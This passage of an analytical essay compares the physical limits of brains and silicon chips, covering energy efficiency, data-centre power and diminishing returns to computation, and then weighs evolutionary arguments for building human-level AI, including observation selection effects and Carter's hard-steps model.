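Sandberg notes that the faster a system thinks, the longer signal delays are by its own standards. Light takes about 0.067 seconds to travel halfway round the Earth. For a machine that thought a million times faster than a person, that delay would be like an 18-hour wait for a person. A very fast mind therefore has to be small, or consist of parts that can do most of their work without exchanging signals.

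The speed of light limits computers, but it leaves room for machines vastly larger than any brain. Brains also face signal delays, and the fastest nerve signals travel at about 100 metres a second, three million times slower than light. Sandberg calculates that a ball of solid diamond could have a radius of about 9,760 kilometres, one and a half times the Earth's, before its own weight crushed the centre. Light would cross it in about 65 milliseconds, roughly six times as long as Cochrane and colleagues allow for a signal to cross a human brain.

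### The limits of present chip designs

Engineers will run into other limits long before these. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how many arithmetic operations a processor of the current kind could ever do with one joule. They looked at the two main uses of energy in such a chip, which are switching transistors and charging the wires between them. The energy for one operation is

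E = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

Here Q is the energy to switch one transistor, and N is the number of transistors that switch, which is also the number of wires charged. C is a wire's capacitance per metre (how much charge each metre holds per volt), L is the average wire length and V is the voltage.

Ho and colleagues gave each quantity a range. They set Q between 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁸ joules, about 10 to 350 times Landauer's minimum, because a transistor that used only the minimum would make constant errors. They set N between 30 and 3,000 for an operation on 4-bit numbers, the least precise kind that AI systems commonly use. With values from the middle of every range, the transistors use about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules and the wires about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷, which allows about 9 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. When Ho and colleagues sampled from the full ranges, their central estimate was about half of this, 4.7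 × 10¹⁵.

More precise numbers need more circuitry, so for 16-bit operations the ceiling falls to about 2.9 × 10¹⁴ per joule, 207 times what the H100 achieves. The uncertainty is roughly a factor of five in either direction, so the remaining gain could plausibly be anywhere from 40-fold to 1,000-fold. Wires are a large part of the problem because, while transistors have kept shrinking, the capacitance of a millimetre of wire hardly changed between 2007 and 2022.

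Chips have already made some of the possible gains in energy efficiency. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026) reports that a trillion 16-bit operations took 14.14 joules on Nvidia's best data-centre chip of 2016, 1.28 joules on the A100 in 2020 and 0.44 joules on the B200 in 2024. The B200 therefore does about 2.3 × 10¹² operations per joule, about 1/130 of the central estimate of the ceiling. If the long-run improvement reported in Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) continued, chips would reach that estimate in about 14 years.

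Energy efficiency may not keep improving at this rate. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) notes that Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, isn't strictly better per joule than the B200 generation, because each chip uses about twice as much power. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) expects further progress to require new devices and materials. A US Department of Energy roadmap aims for a 100-fold improvement in ten years and a 1,000-fold improvement in twenty, according to *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026). The twenty-year target is well above Ho and colleagues' central estimate, so reaching it would probably take a different kind of chip.

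Such chips might exist one day. Ho and colleagues deliberately left out reversible circuits, analog circuits, optical connections and designs that do arithmetic inside the memory. Their ceiling therefore applies to one family of machines, just as the thickness of a cow's neurons limits one family of brains.

### Brains and chips compared

Nobody knows how many operations a brain does per second, partly because there is no agreed definition of an operation. Jacob Cannell's essay *Brain Efficiency* uses a figure of about 10¹⁵, which is close to the maximum that Merkle calculated from the energy of nerve impulses. *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (2025) gives 10¹⁸. The table shows what each figure implies if a brain uses 25 watts.

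| | Operations per second | Watts | Operations per joule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain, lower figure | 10¹⁵ | 25 | 4 × 10¹³ |
| Brain, higher figure | 10¹⁸ | 25 | 4 × 10¹⁶ |
| B200 chip, 16-bit | 2.3 × 10¹⁵ | 1,000 | 2.3 × 10¹² |
| Ceiling for such chips, 16-bit | | | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ |
| Ceiling for such chips, 4-bit | | | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ |

By this estimate, a brain is between 17 and 17,000 times as efficient as a B200. The efficiency ceilings for present chip designs fall between the low and high estimates for the brain, so silicon might comfortably overtake the brain's efficiency, or it might never catch up without a new kind of chip.

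A commenter on the LessWrong post *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* objects that such comparisons mix two different measures. A chip's rating counts the sums and products it computes from numbers its user supplies, while a count of synapse operations describes what happens inside a brain. By the chip's standard, someone who multiplies two three-digit numbers in ten seconds performs only a tenth of an operation per second. The brain figures are better understood as estimates of how much computing would be enough to imitate a brain's mechanisms. Joe Carlsmith, whom the commenter quotes, points out that a machine that does the same tasks in another way might need much less.

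Total power is much easier to compare. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that the largest AI data centre in November 2026, which Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, had a capacity of about 1,037 megawatts for its computing equipment. Colossus 2 had about 946 and OpenAI's site in Abilene about 824. About one in five such estimates is wrong by more than a factor of 1.4. A Microsoft site in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

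New Carlisle's power capacity equals the power use of more than 40 million human brains, but its computing capacity equals that of far fewer. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that the main processors take about 40 per cent of an AI data centre's power. If a site of New Carlisle's size used B200s, they could do about 10²¹ operations a second at full speed, equivalent to a million brains by the lower figure in the table and a thousand by the higher one.

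Silicon's limits are most clearly higher than the brain's when it comes to power. A brain depends on energy from food and sheds its heat through the blood, while engineers can connect a data centre to another power station. Since mid-2024 the record for power at a single data-centre site has doubled every ten months, and the total capacity of the world's AI data centres reached about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough to power 1.2 billion brains.

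### Whether brains are already near the limit

Cannell thinks the brain's efficiency is close to the best possible, and that no conventional learning machine could do much better on the 10 watts he estimates the brain uses.

A synapse roughly multiplies an incoming signal by a stored strength. Cannell argues that it does so by letting charged particles through, and that random variation in their number limits its precision. To match the accuracy of 8-bit multiplication, it needs about 100,000 particles. If each takes at least 0.1 electronvolts, or 1.6 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, one multiplication takes at least 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules. At 10¹⁵ multiplications a second, the synapses would need at least 1.6 watts. He estimates that signals along the brain's fibres need up to another watt. If these figures are right, the brain uses only a few times the minimum energy.

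Cannell also argues that the brain is slow because energy use rises in proportion to speed. A brain that ran at a million steps a second instead of a thousand would need 10 kilowatts, and one that ran at a billion would need 10 megawatts. A brain-sized object giving off 10 megawatts would be hotter than the surface of the sun. He concludes that a small energy supply is better used on a huge, slow memory than on a small, fast one.

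The part of this case about wires drew the most criticism. Cannell treats a wire as a row of tiles about a nanometre long, each of which copies a bit from the one before and dissipates the minimum energy set by Landauer's limit. This gives a minimum of about 10 femtojoules (10⁻¹⁴ joules) per bit per millimetre. Steven Byrnes, whose reply appears in the *Award Ceremony* post, rejects this model. If someone gradually raises the voltage at one end of a short wire, the voltage rises along the whole wire together. The wire's parts never hold different bits, so nothing gets copied or erased.

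A commenter, spxtr, tested the claimed minimum against a real product. When one watt enters a particular 100-metre coaxial cable, 0.906 watts are lost as heat. The cable can carry about 160 billion bits a second, so it loses about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, less than a hundredth of Cannell's minimum. A thick cable isn't a practical way to connect transistors, and spxtr agrees that the wires in chips use 10 to 100 femtojoules. But he attributes this to engineering constraints, which better engineering might relax. The contest's organizer, who had been sympathetic to Cannell's view and had given a talk on it, became much more sceptical and now thinks the tile model is probably invalid.

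Even if Cannell were right about everything, his conclusion would be about how much thinking can be done per watt, and a machine doesn't have to run on 10 watts. The 10 megawatts that would melt a fast brain are about 1 per cent of New Carlisle's capacity. A data centre can spread the heat over a large building, though this means longer delays between its parts. Cannell also confines his claim to tasks that mattered in evolution, such as seeing, and grants that brains are probably very inefficient at multiplying large numbers.

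### Whether energy rules out superintelligence

Stiefel and Coggan (2020), in *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence*, a preprint later revised, argue that energy will stop anyone from building a superintelligence with present technology. Their estimate of the power it would need is

E(ASI) = E(brain) × f × G × s

E(brain) is the power a brain uses, which they put at 12 watts. The factor f is how many times more energy a computer needs for the same thinking, G is the number of people whose combined intelligence the machine has to match, and s is the factor by which it has to exceed them. They set G at 8 million, to represent the people who plan and coordinate human affairs, and s at 3, because a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. With f at 2.7 × 10¹⁴, the machine would need about 8 × 10²² watts. In a more optimistic version, with G at 1 and f a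 thousand times smaller, it would need 10¹³ watts, about eight times the generating capacity of the United States.

The result depends mostly on f, which they base on the Blue Brain Project's detailed simulation of part of a mouse's brain. The simulation used 270 kilowatts for 10 million neurons and took more than eight hours for each second of brain activity. At the same speed, simulating the 100 billion neurons they assume for a human brain would take 2.7 gigawatts. Eight hours is 28,800 seconds, so running in real time would take about 78,000 gigawatts.

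These figures don't lead to Stiefel and Coggan's answer. Their slowdown of 300,000 is about ten times too high, and their figure for the brain's advantage before correcting for the slowdown is also about four times what 2.7 gigawatts implies. For the optimistic version, dividing 78,000 gigawatts by a thousand and multiplying by three gives about 230 gigawatts. This is a huge amount of power, but it is about a fifth of US capacity rather than eight times it.

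A more basic problem is the assumption that a machine must compute as much as a detailed simulation of a brain. Stiefel and Coggan say they don't count "shortcuts" as solutions, but most successful machines are shortcuts in this sense. A pocket calculator multiplies large numbers on the power of a tiny solar cell, without simulating a brain. Epoch AI reports that a chatbot query takes less energy than a microwave oven uses in ten seconds. For a 1,000-watt oven, that is 10,000 joules, which a brain uses in about seven minutes.

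The argument shows that building an intelligent machine by copying brains in molecular detail would take a very large amount of energy, but not how much energy other methods would need. Stiefel and Coggan don't think superintelligence is impossible in principle, but they expect it to need something closer to biology than today's chips.

### Speed, copies and better thinking

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three advantages a machine can gain from extra computing power. It can think the same thoughts faster, run many copies of itself at once, or think better thoughts.

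Speed is the easiest benefit of more computation to picture. A program that did everything a good engineer does, but a thousand times faster, would finish a year's thinking in less than nine hours. But much of an engineer's year may be spent waiting for a part to arrive or a test to finish. Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which 90 are thinking and 10 are waiting for an experiment. However fast the thinking gets, the project will still take more than 10 days, so faster thinking alone can't make it ten times as fast.

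Brains can't be copied, but a program that has learned a trade can be on a thousand machines the same day. A person who has learned one has to teach others over several years. Cannell points out that memory limits make it natural to run many copies of an AI. By his estimate, a single graphics processor has enough computing power for a brain-sized network but less than a thousandth of the memory. Holding one such network therefore takes about a thousand processors, which together have enough computing power to run a thousand copies of it.

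How many copies the world could support depends on how much computation and power each mind needs, and guesses about both differ widely. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) calculates that 1 per cent of the world's power, at unchanged efficiency, would allow about 10²³ operations a second, enough for 100 million minds at 10¹⁵ operations a second each, but only 100,000 at 10¹⁸. A comment on *USD250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* calculates that all the world's power could run 250 million minds at 20 kilowatts each. Cannell hopes for 1 kilowatt or less, which would allow billions.

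A million copies of a program aren't a million times as intelligent as one. If a program has an even chance of solving a problem and every attempt is independent, ten copies will all fail only once in 1,024 tries. But if the program fails because it lacks some idea, all the copies lack it too. Copies also help more when it is easy to recognize a right answer. A computer can check a million attempts at a mathematical proof, but there is no way to tell which of a million opinions about whether to go to war is best.

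Extra speed or extra copies can help machines understand more than people only if there is some way to turn more computation into better answers. Chess programs can do this by looking further ahead, which usually finds better moves. For many other problems, nobody knows a method that keeps improving as computing power grows.

### How quickly the returns diminish

Training is one way to turn computation into ability. Engineers have found that a neural network's errors fall along a fairly smooth curve as they spend more computation on training it. These curves, known as scaling laws, often have roughly the form

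reducible error = a × C⁻ᵇ

where C is the amount of computation and a and b are constants. The reducible error leaves out what nothing could predict, such as the next number in a fair lottery. Cannell argues that brains follow a law of this kind too.

When b is small, reducing the error takes a lot more computation. If b is 0.05, for example, ten times the computation removes about 11 per cent of the reducible error, and halving the error takes 2²⁰ times the computation, or about a million times. Halving it again takes another factor of a million. More data or a better method can lower the whole curve, so the law describes the effect of more computation when the approach stays the same.

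Some diminishing returns come from the problem itself rather than from how networks learn. Suppose the errors in a weather forecast double every two days. If better instruments make the starting measurements 1,000 times more accurate, the error needs about ten doublings to return to its old size, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. The improvement therefore extends the useful forecast by about 20 days, and another thousandfold improvement would add only about 20 more.

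Searching through every combination is similar. If each added item doubles the number of combinations, a million times the computing power allows about 20 more items. The truth-table test for a logical formula is a search of this kind, with one row for every combination of true and false. Even Lloyd's one-kilogram computer, checking 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ rows a second for a year, could only finish the table for a formula with about 193 variables. No intelligence could do much better by this method, but a cleverer one might find a method that doesn't check every row.

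A small gain in accuracy can also turn a useless system into a valuable one. Suppose a task has 1,000 steps and any mistake ruins the result. A system that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will succeed about once in 23,000 attempts. At 99.9 per cent, it will succeed more than a third of the time, though it might look only a little better on a graph of errors per step.

### Thorstad's case for slowing returns

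In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) makes one of the fullest cases that returns will diminish. He argues against the idea that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may reach something like human intelligence, but doubts that they could then improve fast enough, for long enough, to leave people far behind.

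Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first and each later one takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 new drugs approved in the United States, but by the 2000s it produced fewer than one. Computer chips have followed the same pattern. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but semiconductor research became 18 times less productive, so keeping up that pace took far more people and money. He thinks AI researchers would run out of easy discoveries too, because the difficulty comes from the problem, whoever is working on it.

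He also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. He cites Thompson and colleagues (2022), who looked at chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved at best linearly. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, but hardly anyone would claim that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

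Bostrom's model of self-improvement shows how much depends on such facts. In it, a machine's intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort spent improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it further. If the machine does the work itself, the effort equals its intelligence, I. The table gives the results in that case for three assumptions about difficulty, starting from an intelligence of 1.

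| Difficulty of the next improvement | I after 0.5 units of time | I after 0.9 units | Later growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls as intelligence rises (1/I) | 2 | 10 | Infinite after 1 unit |
| Stays the same (1) | 1.6 | 2.5 | Exponential |
| Rises with intelligence (I) | 1.5 | 1.9 | A straight line |

Bostrom defends the claim that difficulty falls by supposing that computers' ability doubled every 18 months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that both assumptions are wrong because effort rose steeply and ability grew much more slowly than transistor counts. His objection to this evidence seems right, but it doesn't follow that difficulty will rise fast enough to stop growth. The table shows that the machine keeps improving for ever even if difficulty rises steadily.

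Defenders of rapid progress can also point out that chip research kept its pace despite falling productivity because the effort grew. If AI systems can do research, more computing power means more researchers. Progress then depends on whether the number of researchers grows faster than the difficulty of the problems. Thorstad acknowledges that Davidson (2021) and Roodman (2020) already include falling research productivity in their models of growth, but he replies that even a small decline adds up. If each doubling of ability takes 10 per cent more effort than the one before, the fiftieth takes more than 100 times the effort of the first. But if the workforce also doubled each time, it would easily keep up. Bottlenecks such as building factories and power stations, which Thorstad also stresses, could keep the workforce from growing that fast.

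The evidence from chess also depends on the scale used to measure skill. Chess players have Elo ratings, in which a player with a 400-point lead should score about ten times as many game points as the opponent, and a player with an 800-point lead about a hundred times as many. A linear rise in Elo is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Thorstad is right that exponential growth in computing power brings only linear gains in ratings, but this doesn't show that the gains have small effects. It is also unclear whether intelligence in general has a natural scale on which its growth could be judged slow.

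The philosopher David Chalmers uses human examples to argue that small differences in ability can matter enormously. Turing, he says, wasn't very different from an average person, yet he designed a computer, which the average person did not. Thorstad answers that this is a single case from the earliest days of computing, when much remained to be discovered, and that many people more intelligent than Turing designed no computers. He is right that one case can't show that returns will stay high through many rounds of improvement. But it does suggest that returns can be high at some points, which a smooth curve of diminishing returns would not show.

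Thorstad's arguments are strongest against a sudden explosion of intelligence, within days or months. They are much weaker against Rees, who allows centuries for machines to overtake people. Machines can keep improving despite diminishing returns. Chess programs surpassed the world champion even though each gain in rating took more computing power than the last.

### How much higher silicon's ceiling is

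Silicon's advantage over the brain is very uneven. Machines already exceed a single brain by a factor of millions in total power and signal speed. Their advantage in memory may become even larger. Cannell estimates that the brain's synapses store about 10¹⁵ bits, or 10¹² per cubic centimetre. A molecular memory of the kind Sandberg describes could in theory hold about 5 × 10²¹ bits per cubic centimetre, though nobody has built one for use in a computer. Brains are probably still more energy-efficient, and present chip designs might reach their limit before they catch up.

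Ho and colleagues' central estimate leaves room for a 130-fold gain by the B200's successors, or about seven doublings. With the same power supply, that gain would add seven items to an exhaustive search, or two weeks to the forecast whose errors double every two days. It would also let a data centre run 130 times as many copies of any program it runs now. If that program could do useful research, the extra copies might matter far more than the extra items or days. Rees was therefore wrong that silicon has no comparable limits, but its limits are high enough for his argument to hold wherever people find methods that turn more computation into better thinking.

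## What the evolution of intelligence shows about building it

High physical limits help machines only if people can find designs that make good use of them. Natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes this as a common argument that AGI is feasible. It is a strong argument that intelligence is physically possible, but a much weaker one that people will build it soon.

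### Possible, and feasible soon

The roboticist Hans Moravec has argued this way since the 1970s. He compared intelligence to heavier-than-air flight, which birds, bats and insects showed to be possible long before people managed it. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, quote him as saying that evolved intelligence should give us "great confidence that we can achieve the same in short order". The philosopher David Chalmers states the argument more formally:

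1. Evolution produced human intelligence, by mechanical and non-miraculous means.
2. If evolution can do that, people can probably produce human-level AI before long.
3. So people can probably produce human-level AI before long.

If the first premise is true, some arrangements of matter are intelligent, and no law of nature forbids them. This would be true even if intelligence had evolved only once in the universe. But it doesn't follow that a digital computer could be one of those arrangements. That conclusion needs a further premise, such as the physical Church-Turing thesis. It also doesn't follow that anything could be more intelligent than people.

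Because Chalmers's second premise includes the words "before long", it needs some reason to think that people can find a design for intelligence with the time, ingenuity and computing power they will have. People watched birds for thousands of years before anyone built an aeroplane, and nobody could have predicted the date by studying birds.

### Two versions of the argument

Shulman and Bostrom describe two ways to supply that reason. The argument from problem difficulty treats evolution's success as a sign that the problem is not too hard:

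1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then producing human intelligence is not extremely hard for evolution.
3. If it is not extremely hard for evolution, it is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before long.

They accept premise 1 and are willing to grant premise 4. Premise 3 depends on how engineers compare with evolution. In his slides for a talk, *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman points out that people have mastered fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission, all of which are hard for evolution. He therefore treats the difficulty of a problem for evolution as an upper limit on its difficulty for us. But no engineer has built a machine that grows from a seed, as an oak does, so evolution is still ahead in some respects. Premise 3 thus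 needs separate evidence that people are good at this kind of problem. And if engineers were good enough to solve even problems that are extremely hard for evolution, nobody would need the evolutionary argument.

The argument from evolutionary algorithms keeps premises 1 and 2 but relies on genetic algorithms, which breed programs by selection, rather than on engineers' cleverness. If computers will soon be fast enough to repeat all the relevant natural selection in a reasonable time, people can produce intelligence as evolution did, without understanding it. This replaces a vague premise about difficulty with one about computing power, which people can try to calculate.

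Both arguments need premise 2, which is less obvious than it sounds. Evolution did produce human intelligence, but with enough luck evolution can succeed at something extremely hard, just as people can.

### Why our own existence is weak evidence

Shulman and Bostrom compare two cases. In the easy case, there are many simple designs for intelligence, and small improvements lead smoothly from the first nervous systems to human brains. Human-level intelligence then develops on most planets with life. In the hard case, workable designs are rare and no smooth path leads to them, so human-level intelligence develops on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life.

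Whether intelligence evolves easily or almost never, everyone who asks how likely it is to evolve lives on a planet where it did. Similarly, a reporter who interviews only lottery winners will find that all of them won, whether the odds were one in ten or one in ten million. This bias is called an observation selection effect, and it arises because the evidence comes only from places that produced observers.

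The effect doesn't apply to everything that evolved. Shulman contrasts intelligence with sonar, which bats and dolphins use to find prey. People could have evolved on a planet without sonar, and probably would have if sonar were extremely hard to evolve. Its presence on Earth is therefore good evidence that it isn't extremely hard to evolve. The same is true of flight. Moravec's comparison with birds therefore leaves out an important difference, since people could not have found themselves on a planet where human intelligence had never evolved.

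### Two rules for reasoning about one's own existence

People disagree about whether our existence gives us any evidence about the two cases. Shulman and Bostrom explain the dispute with a thought experiment. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10; if tails, he creates a thousand, in rooms 1 to 1,000. Each person knows all this but can't see the other rooms. Suppose one of them, Ruth, learns that she is in one of the first ten rooms. How likely should she think it is that the coin landed heads?

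Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), she should reason as if she were a random member of a reference class, the group of observers she counts herself among. If the class includes everyone God created, she should start by thinking heads and tails equally likely. After heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, but after tails only one person in a hundred is, so her room number makes heads 100 times as likely as tails.

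Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), her existence is also evidence that there are many observers. Tails produces 100 times as many people, so before she learns her room number she should think tails 100 times as likely as heads. Her room number then favours heads by the same factor, so the two effects cancel out.

| Rule | Probability of heads before she learns her room | Probability of heads after |
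|---|---|---|
| SSA | 1/2 | 100/101 |
| SSA with SIA | 1/101 | 1/2 |

If we replace Ruth with humanity and take all evolved intelligent beings as the reference class, then under SSA our existence doesn't help us tell the easy case from the hard one. In both cases, every member of the class comes from a planet where intelligence evolved. Finding sonar on Earth, however, is evidence of how often sonar evolves on such planets. If someone thinks it equally likely that sonar evolves on 1 per cent or on 100 per cent of them, finding it on Earth makes the higher figure 100 times as likely as the lower.

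SIA favours the easy case, because the easy case produces about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many observers like us. Even if all the other evidence favoured the hard case by a trillion trillion to one, someone who used SIA would still think the easy case about 10⁹⁷⁶ times as likely. But SIA does not favour the view that intelligence evolves as easily as possible. Human beings appeared 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed and see no sign of aliens. If intelligence arose quickly on every planet with life, fewer observers would find themselves in that position.

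Premise 2 is therefore safe for anyone who accepts SIA, but SIA has strange consequences. Anyone who thinks there is even the slightest chance that infinitely many observers like us exist must become certain that they do. Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, add that SIA would make it hard to reject a theory that every planet has an unimaginably large number of copies on "other planes". The problem with SSA is that its answers depend on the reference class. If Ruth counts only people who know they are in the first ten rooms, she learns nothing about the coin from her room number. Philosophers disagree about which rule is right, so an argument for AI that depends entirely on SIA is not very secure.

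### Octopuses, crows and elephants

Without SIA, the best evidence about premise 2 comes from evolutionary steps that were not needed to produce people. *Observational Selection Effects in Quantum Cosmology* (2007) states that only steps outside our own ancestral line can be argued to be probable, and suggests examining octopuses.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago. It was a tiny worm-like animal with a very primitive nervous system, and earthworms also descend from it. Octopuses nevertheless evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the ability to use tools. The ancestors of crows separated from ours about 300 million years ago, and those of elephants about 100 million years ago. Without any training, a crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants use tools, have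 some sense of number and can pass a mirror self-recognition test.

The intelligence of octopuses and crows is an example of convergent evolution, in which separate lineages evolve the same trait without inheriting it from a common ancestor. Humans could have evolved even if octopuses and crows had not become intelligent, so the animals' intelligence is evidence that evolution can get from a very simple nervous system to complex learning without extraordinary luck.

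The evidence has several weaknesses. All these animals inherited neurons from the same ancestor, so evolving neurons might have taken any amount of luck. The ancestor might also have had some less obvious feature that made intelligence possible later, as happened with eyes. Eyes evolved separately in many lineages and have very different structures, but they all use opsins, proteins that the animals' common ancestor already had. Crows and elephants may also have shared a later piece of luck. If the asteroid impact that killed the large dinosaurs opened the way to bigger brains, it did so for both birds and mammals, though it is harder to see how it could have helped octopuses.

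These animals may also have a kind of intelligence that can't develop into ours. Shulman and Bostrom compare it to a chess program, which beats people at chess but isn't a step towards a program that can do everything else. No other living species has reached the human level. *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence* (2021) infers with some confidence that nature does not have a high capacity for human-like intelligence, though it adds that this does not make intelligence itself unlikely.

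The absence of a second human-like species is weaker evidence than it seems that intelligence is hard to evolve. Humans have driven many animals to extinction and have taken over the way of life that a second tool-making species would need. If the first species to become this intelligent usually prevents others from doing so, most civilizations will be alone on their planets, no matter how easily intelligence evolves.

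Shulman concludes that one of three things must be true: human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily, the step from animals like crows to people is very difficult, or a lucky event much earlier gave the common ancestor a kind of brain that later evolution could easily extend. In the first case, premise 2 is true. In the other two, engineers might face a problem that evolution solved only by luck, although in the last they could at least study the solution in a living animal.

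### Carter's argument from timing

The timing of evolution is another kind of evidence. Evolution took about 4 billion years to produce people, and in roughly another billion years the brightening Sun will probably make the Earth too hot for complex life. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter made a similar comparison, between the time people took to evolve and the Sun's total lifetime, and argued from it that intelligent life is rare.

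The time intelligence typically takes to evolve has no obvious connection with the lifetime of a star, so Carter thought it would be a surprising coincidence if the two were about equal. Intelligence probably takes either much less time than a planet has, or much more. If it took much less, it should have appeared when the Earth was young. It didn't, so Carter concluded that it typically takes much more. On nearly all planets, time would then run out before intelligence evolved, and on the few where it did evolve, it would tend to appear late, as it did on Earth.

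Carter proposed that the delay comes from a few "hard steps", which intelligence requires and which would each take longer, on average, than the planet stays habitable. The economist Robin Hanson uses locks to show how long such steps take when they succeed. Suppose a burglar has an hour to open two locks, one after the other, by trying combinations at random. The first takes ten hours on average and the second a million years. Almost every burglar will fail. But among the rare burglars who succeed, each lock takes about 20 minutes on average, and about 20 minutes are left at the end. The times of successful burglars are therefore almost useless for telling which lock was harder.

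The habitable time left after the last hard step gives some indication of how many steps there were, because more steps leave less time. With *n* hard steps, the chance of finishing within a time *t* is proportional to *t*ⁿ. Human beings appeared about four fifths of the way through the Earth's habitable period. Among planets where intelligence evolves while they are habitable, the share where it appears this early is therefore about 0.8ⁿ. That is 21 per cent for seven hard steps, about 1 per cent for 20, and about one in five billion for 100. The Earth's history fits a handful of hard steps well, but not hundreds.

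This helps the argument for AI, since it rules out a history in which luck constantly helped brains to improve. Shulman and Bostrom also infer that at most one hard step has occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. But a single step can be as hard as the second lock, and engineers might have to repeat it.

The dates of evolutionary steps can also hide another kind of bad luck. Suppose the first nervous system to evolve always takes over its planet, and only one design in a million can lead to human-level intelligence. Nervous systems could then appear quickly everywhere, while almost every planet got a design that could not lead there. Observers on the lucky planets would see nothing unusual in the dates. *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* describes a similar effect, in which a critical step happens sooner if it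 competes with a faster change that leads to a dead end. Engineers might reach dead ends too, but they can abandon a design and start again much more easily than evolution can.

### Whether there were any hard steps

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues turned Carter's reasoning into a Bayesian calculation, which starts with probabilities for different hypotheses and adjusts them to fit the evidence. They considered four transitions: the origins of life, complex cells with nuclei, sexual reproduction and intelligence. They assumed the expected wait for each could be anywhere between the time a bacterium takes to divide and 10¹⁹ years, with every order of magnitude equally likely.

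In one version with all four transitions, these starting assumptions give an 18 per cent probability that a planet like the Earth has more than a 1 per cent chance of producing intelligence. When the calculation includes the dates of the transitions on Earth, that probability falls to 0.03 per cent. There is then an 89 per cent probability that the chance is below one in 10²⁴, or about one success for all the stars in the observable universe.

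The evidence changed these figures a lot, but they still depend heavily on the starting assumptions. Fossils can rule out very short waits, but they can't distinguish a wait of a trillion years from one of a billion trillion, because observers would see similar dates either way. The probability of extremely long waits comes mainly from the decision to allow them. With three transitions, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues would have had to exclude every expected wait above about 6 billion years to get an even chance that intelligence is more than 10 per cent likely. They consider such a restriction unreasonable, given how little biologists know about these transitions. That is fair, but it means the result partly reflects ignorance of biology as well as facts about it.

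In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) propose that there were no hard steps, and that people appeared late because the Earth took a long time to become suitable for them. They estimate that humans need at least 53 to 59 per cent of the present level of atmospheric oxygen to live somewhere permanently. The atmosphere reached this level reliably only about 400 million years ago, after some 91 per cent of the Earth's history had passed. Fire needs about 88 per cent of the present level.

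They also question whether a transition that seems to have happened only once must have been unlikely. Other examples may have died out without leaving a trace. Plants inherited the structures they use for photosynthesis from a cell that took in a bacterium more than a billion years ago. Biologists long thought this had happened only once, until they learned that an amoeba called *Paulinella* did much the same thing with a different bacterium 90 to 140 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, and if they had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would have recognized a second case. A successful form of life may also prevent others like it from evolving, by taking the resources they would need or changing the environment.

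Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tested whether oxygen could explain the delay by running a version of their model in which intelligence couldn't begin to evolve until oxygen levels were high enough and vertebrates lived on land. Faster evolution became more likely, but the model still gave a probability of more than 60 per cent that the chance of intelligence was below one in a trillion. Mills and colleagues don't claim to have refuted Carter. They admit that the rise of oxygen might itself have been unlikely, which would replace biological hard steps with geological ones. With only one planet to study, neither side can easily prove its case, though telescopes might soon show whether oxygen-rich atmospheres are common elsewhere.

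Much of this dispute matters more for the search for aliens than for AI. Even if life was extremely unlikely to begin, AI would be no harder to build, because engineers don't have to start from lifeless chemicals or wait for an atmosphere to fill with oxygen. Luck is relevant to AI only if it played a part in the evolution of brains or of what brains learn from one another.

Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, suggest that such luck might have been needed to produce the genetic code and symbolic language, which they argue were the two greatest obstacles. In both cases, the code is useless without something to interpret it, and the interpreter depends on the code. Genes, for example, contain the instructions for building the molecular machinery that reads genes, so evolution had to produce a working pair of code and interpreter. Prokopenko and colleagues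 use game theory to argue that only a narrow range of evolutionary paths leads to such a pair, though they present their overall explanation as a conjecture.

Language may have been the last great obstacle on the way to human intelligence. Engineers don't have to invent it, because people already speak it and have written a vast amount of it down. So a step that was extremely hard for evolution need not be hard for AI designers if they can use what evolution produced.

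### How much computation evolution used

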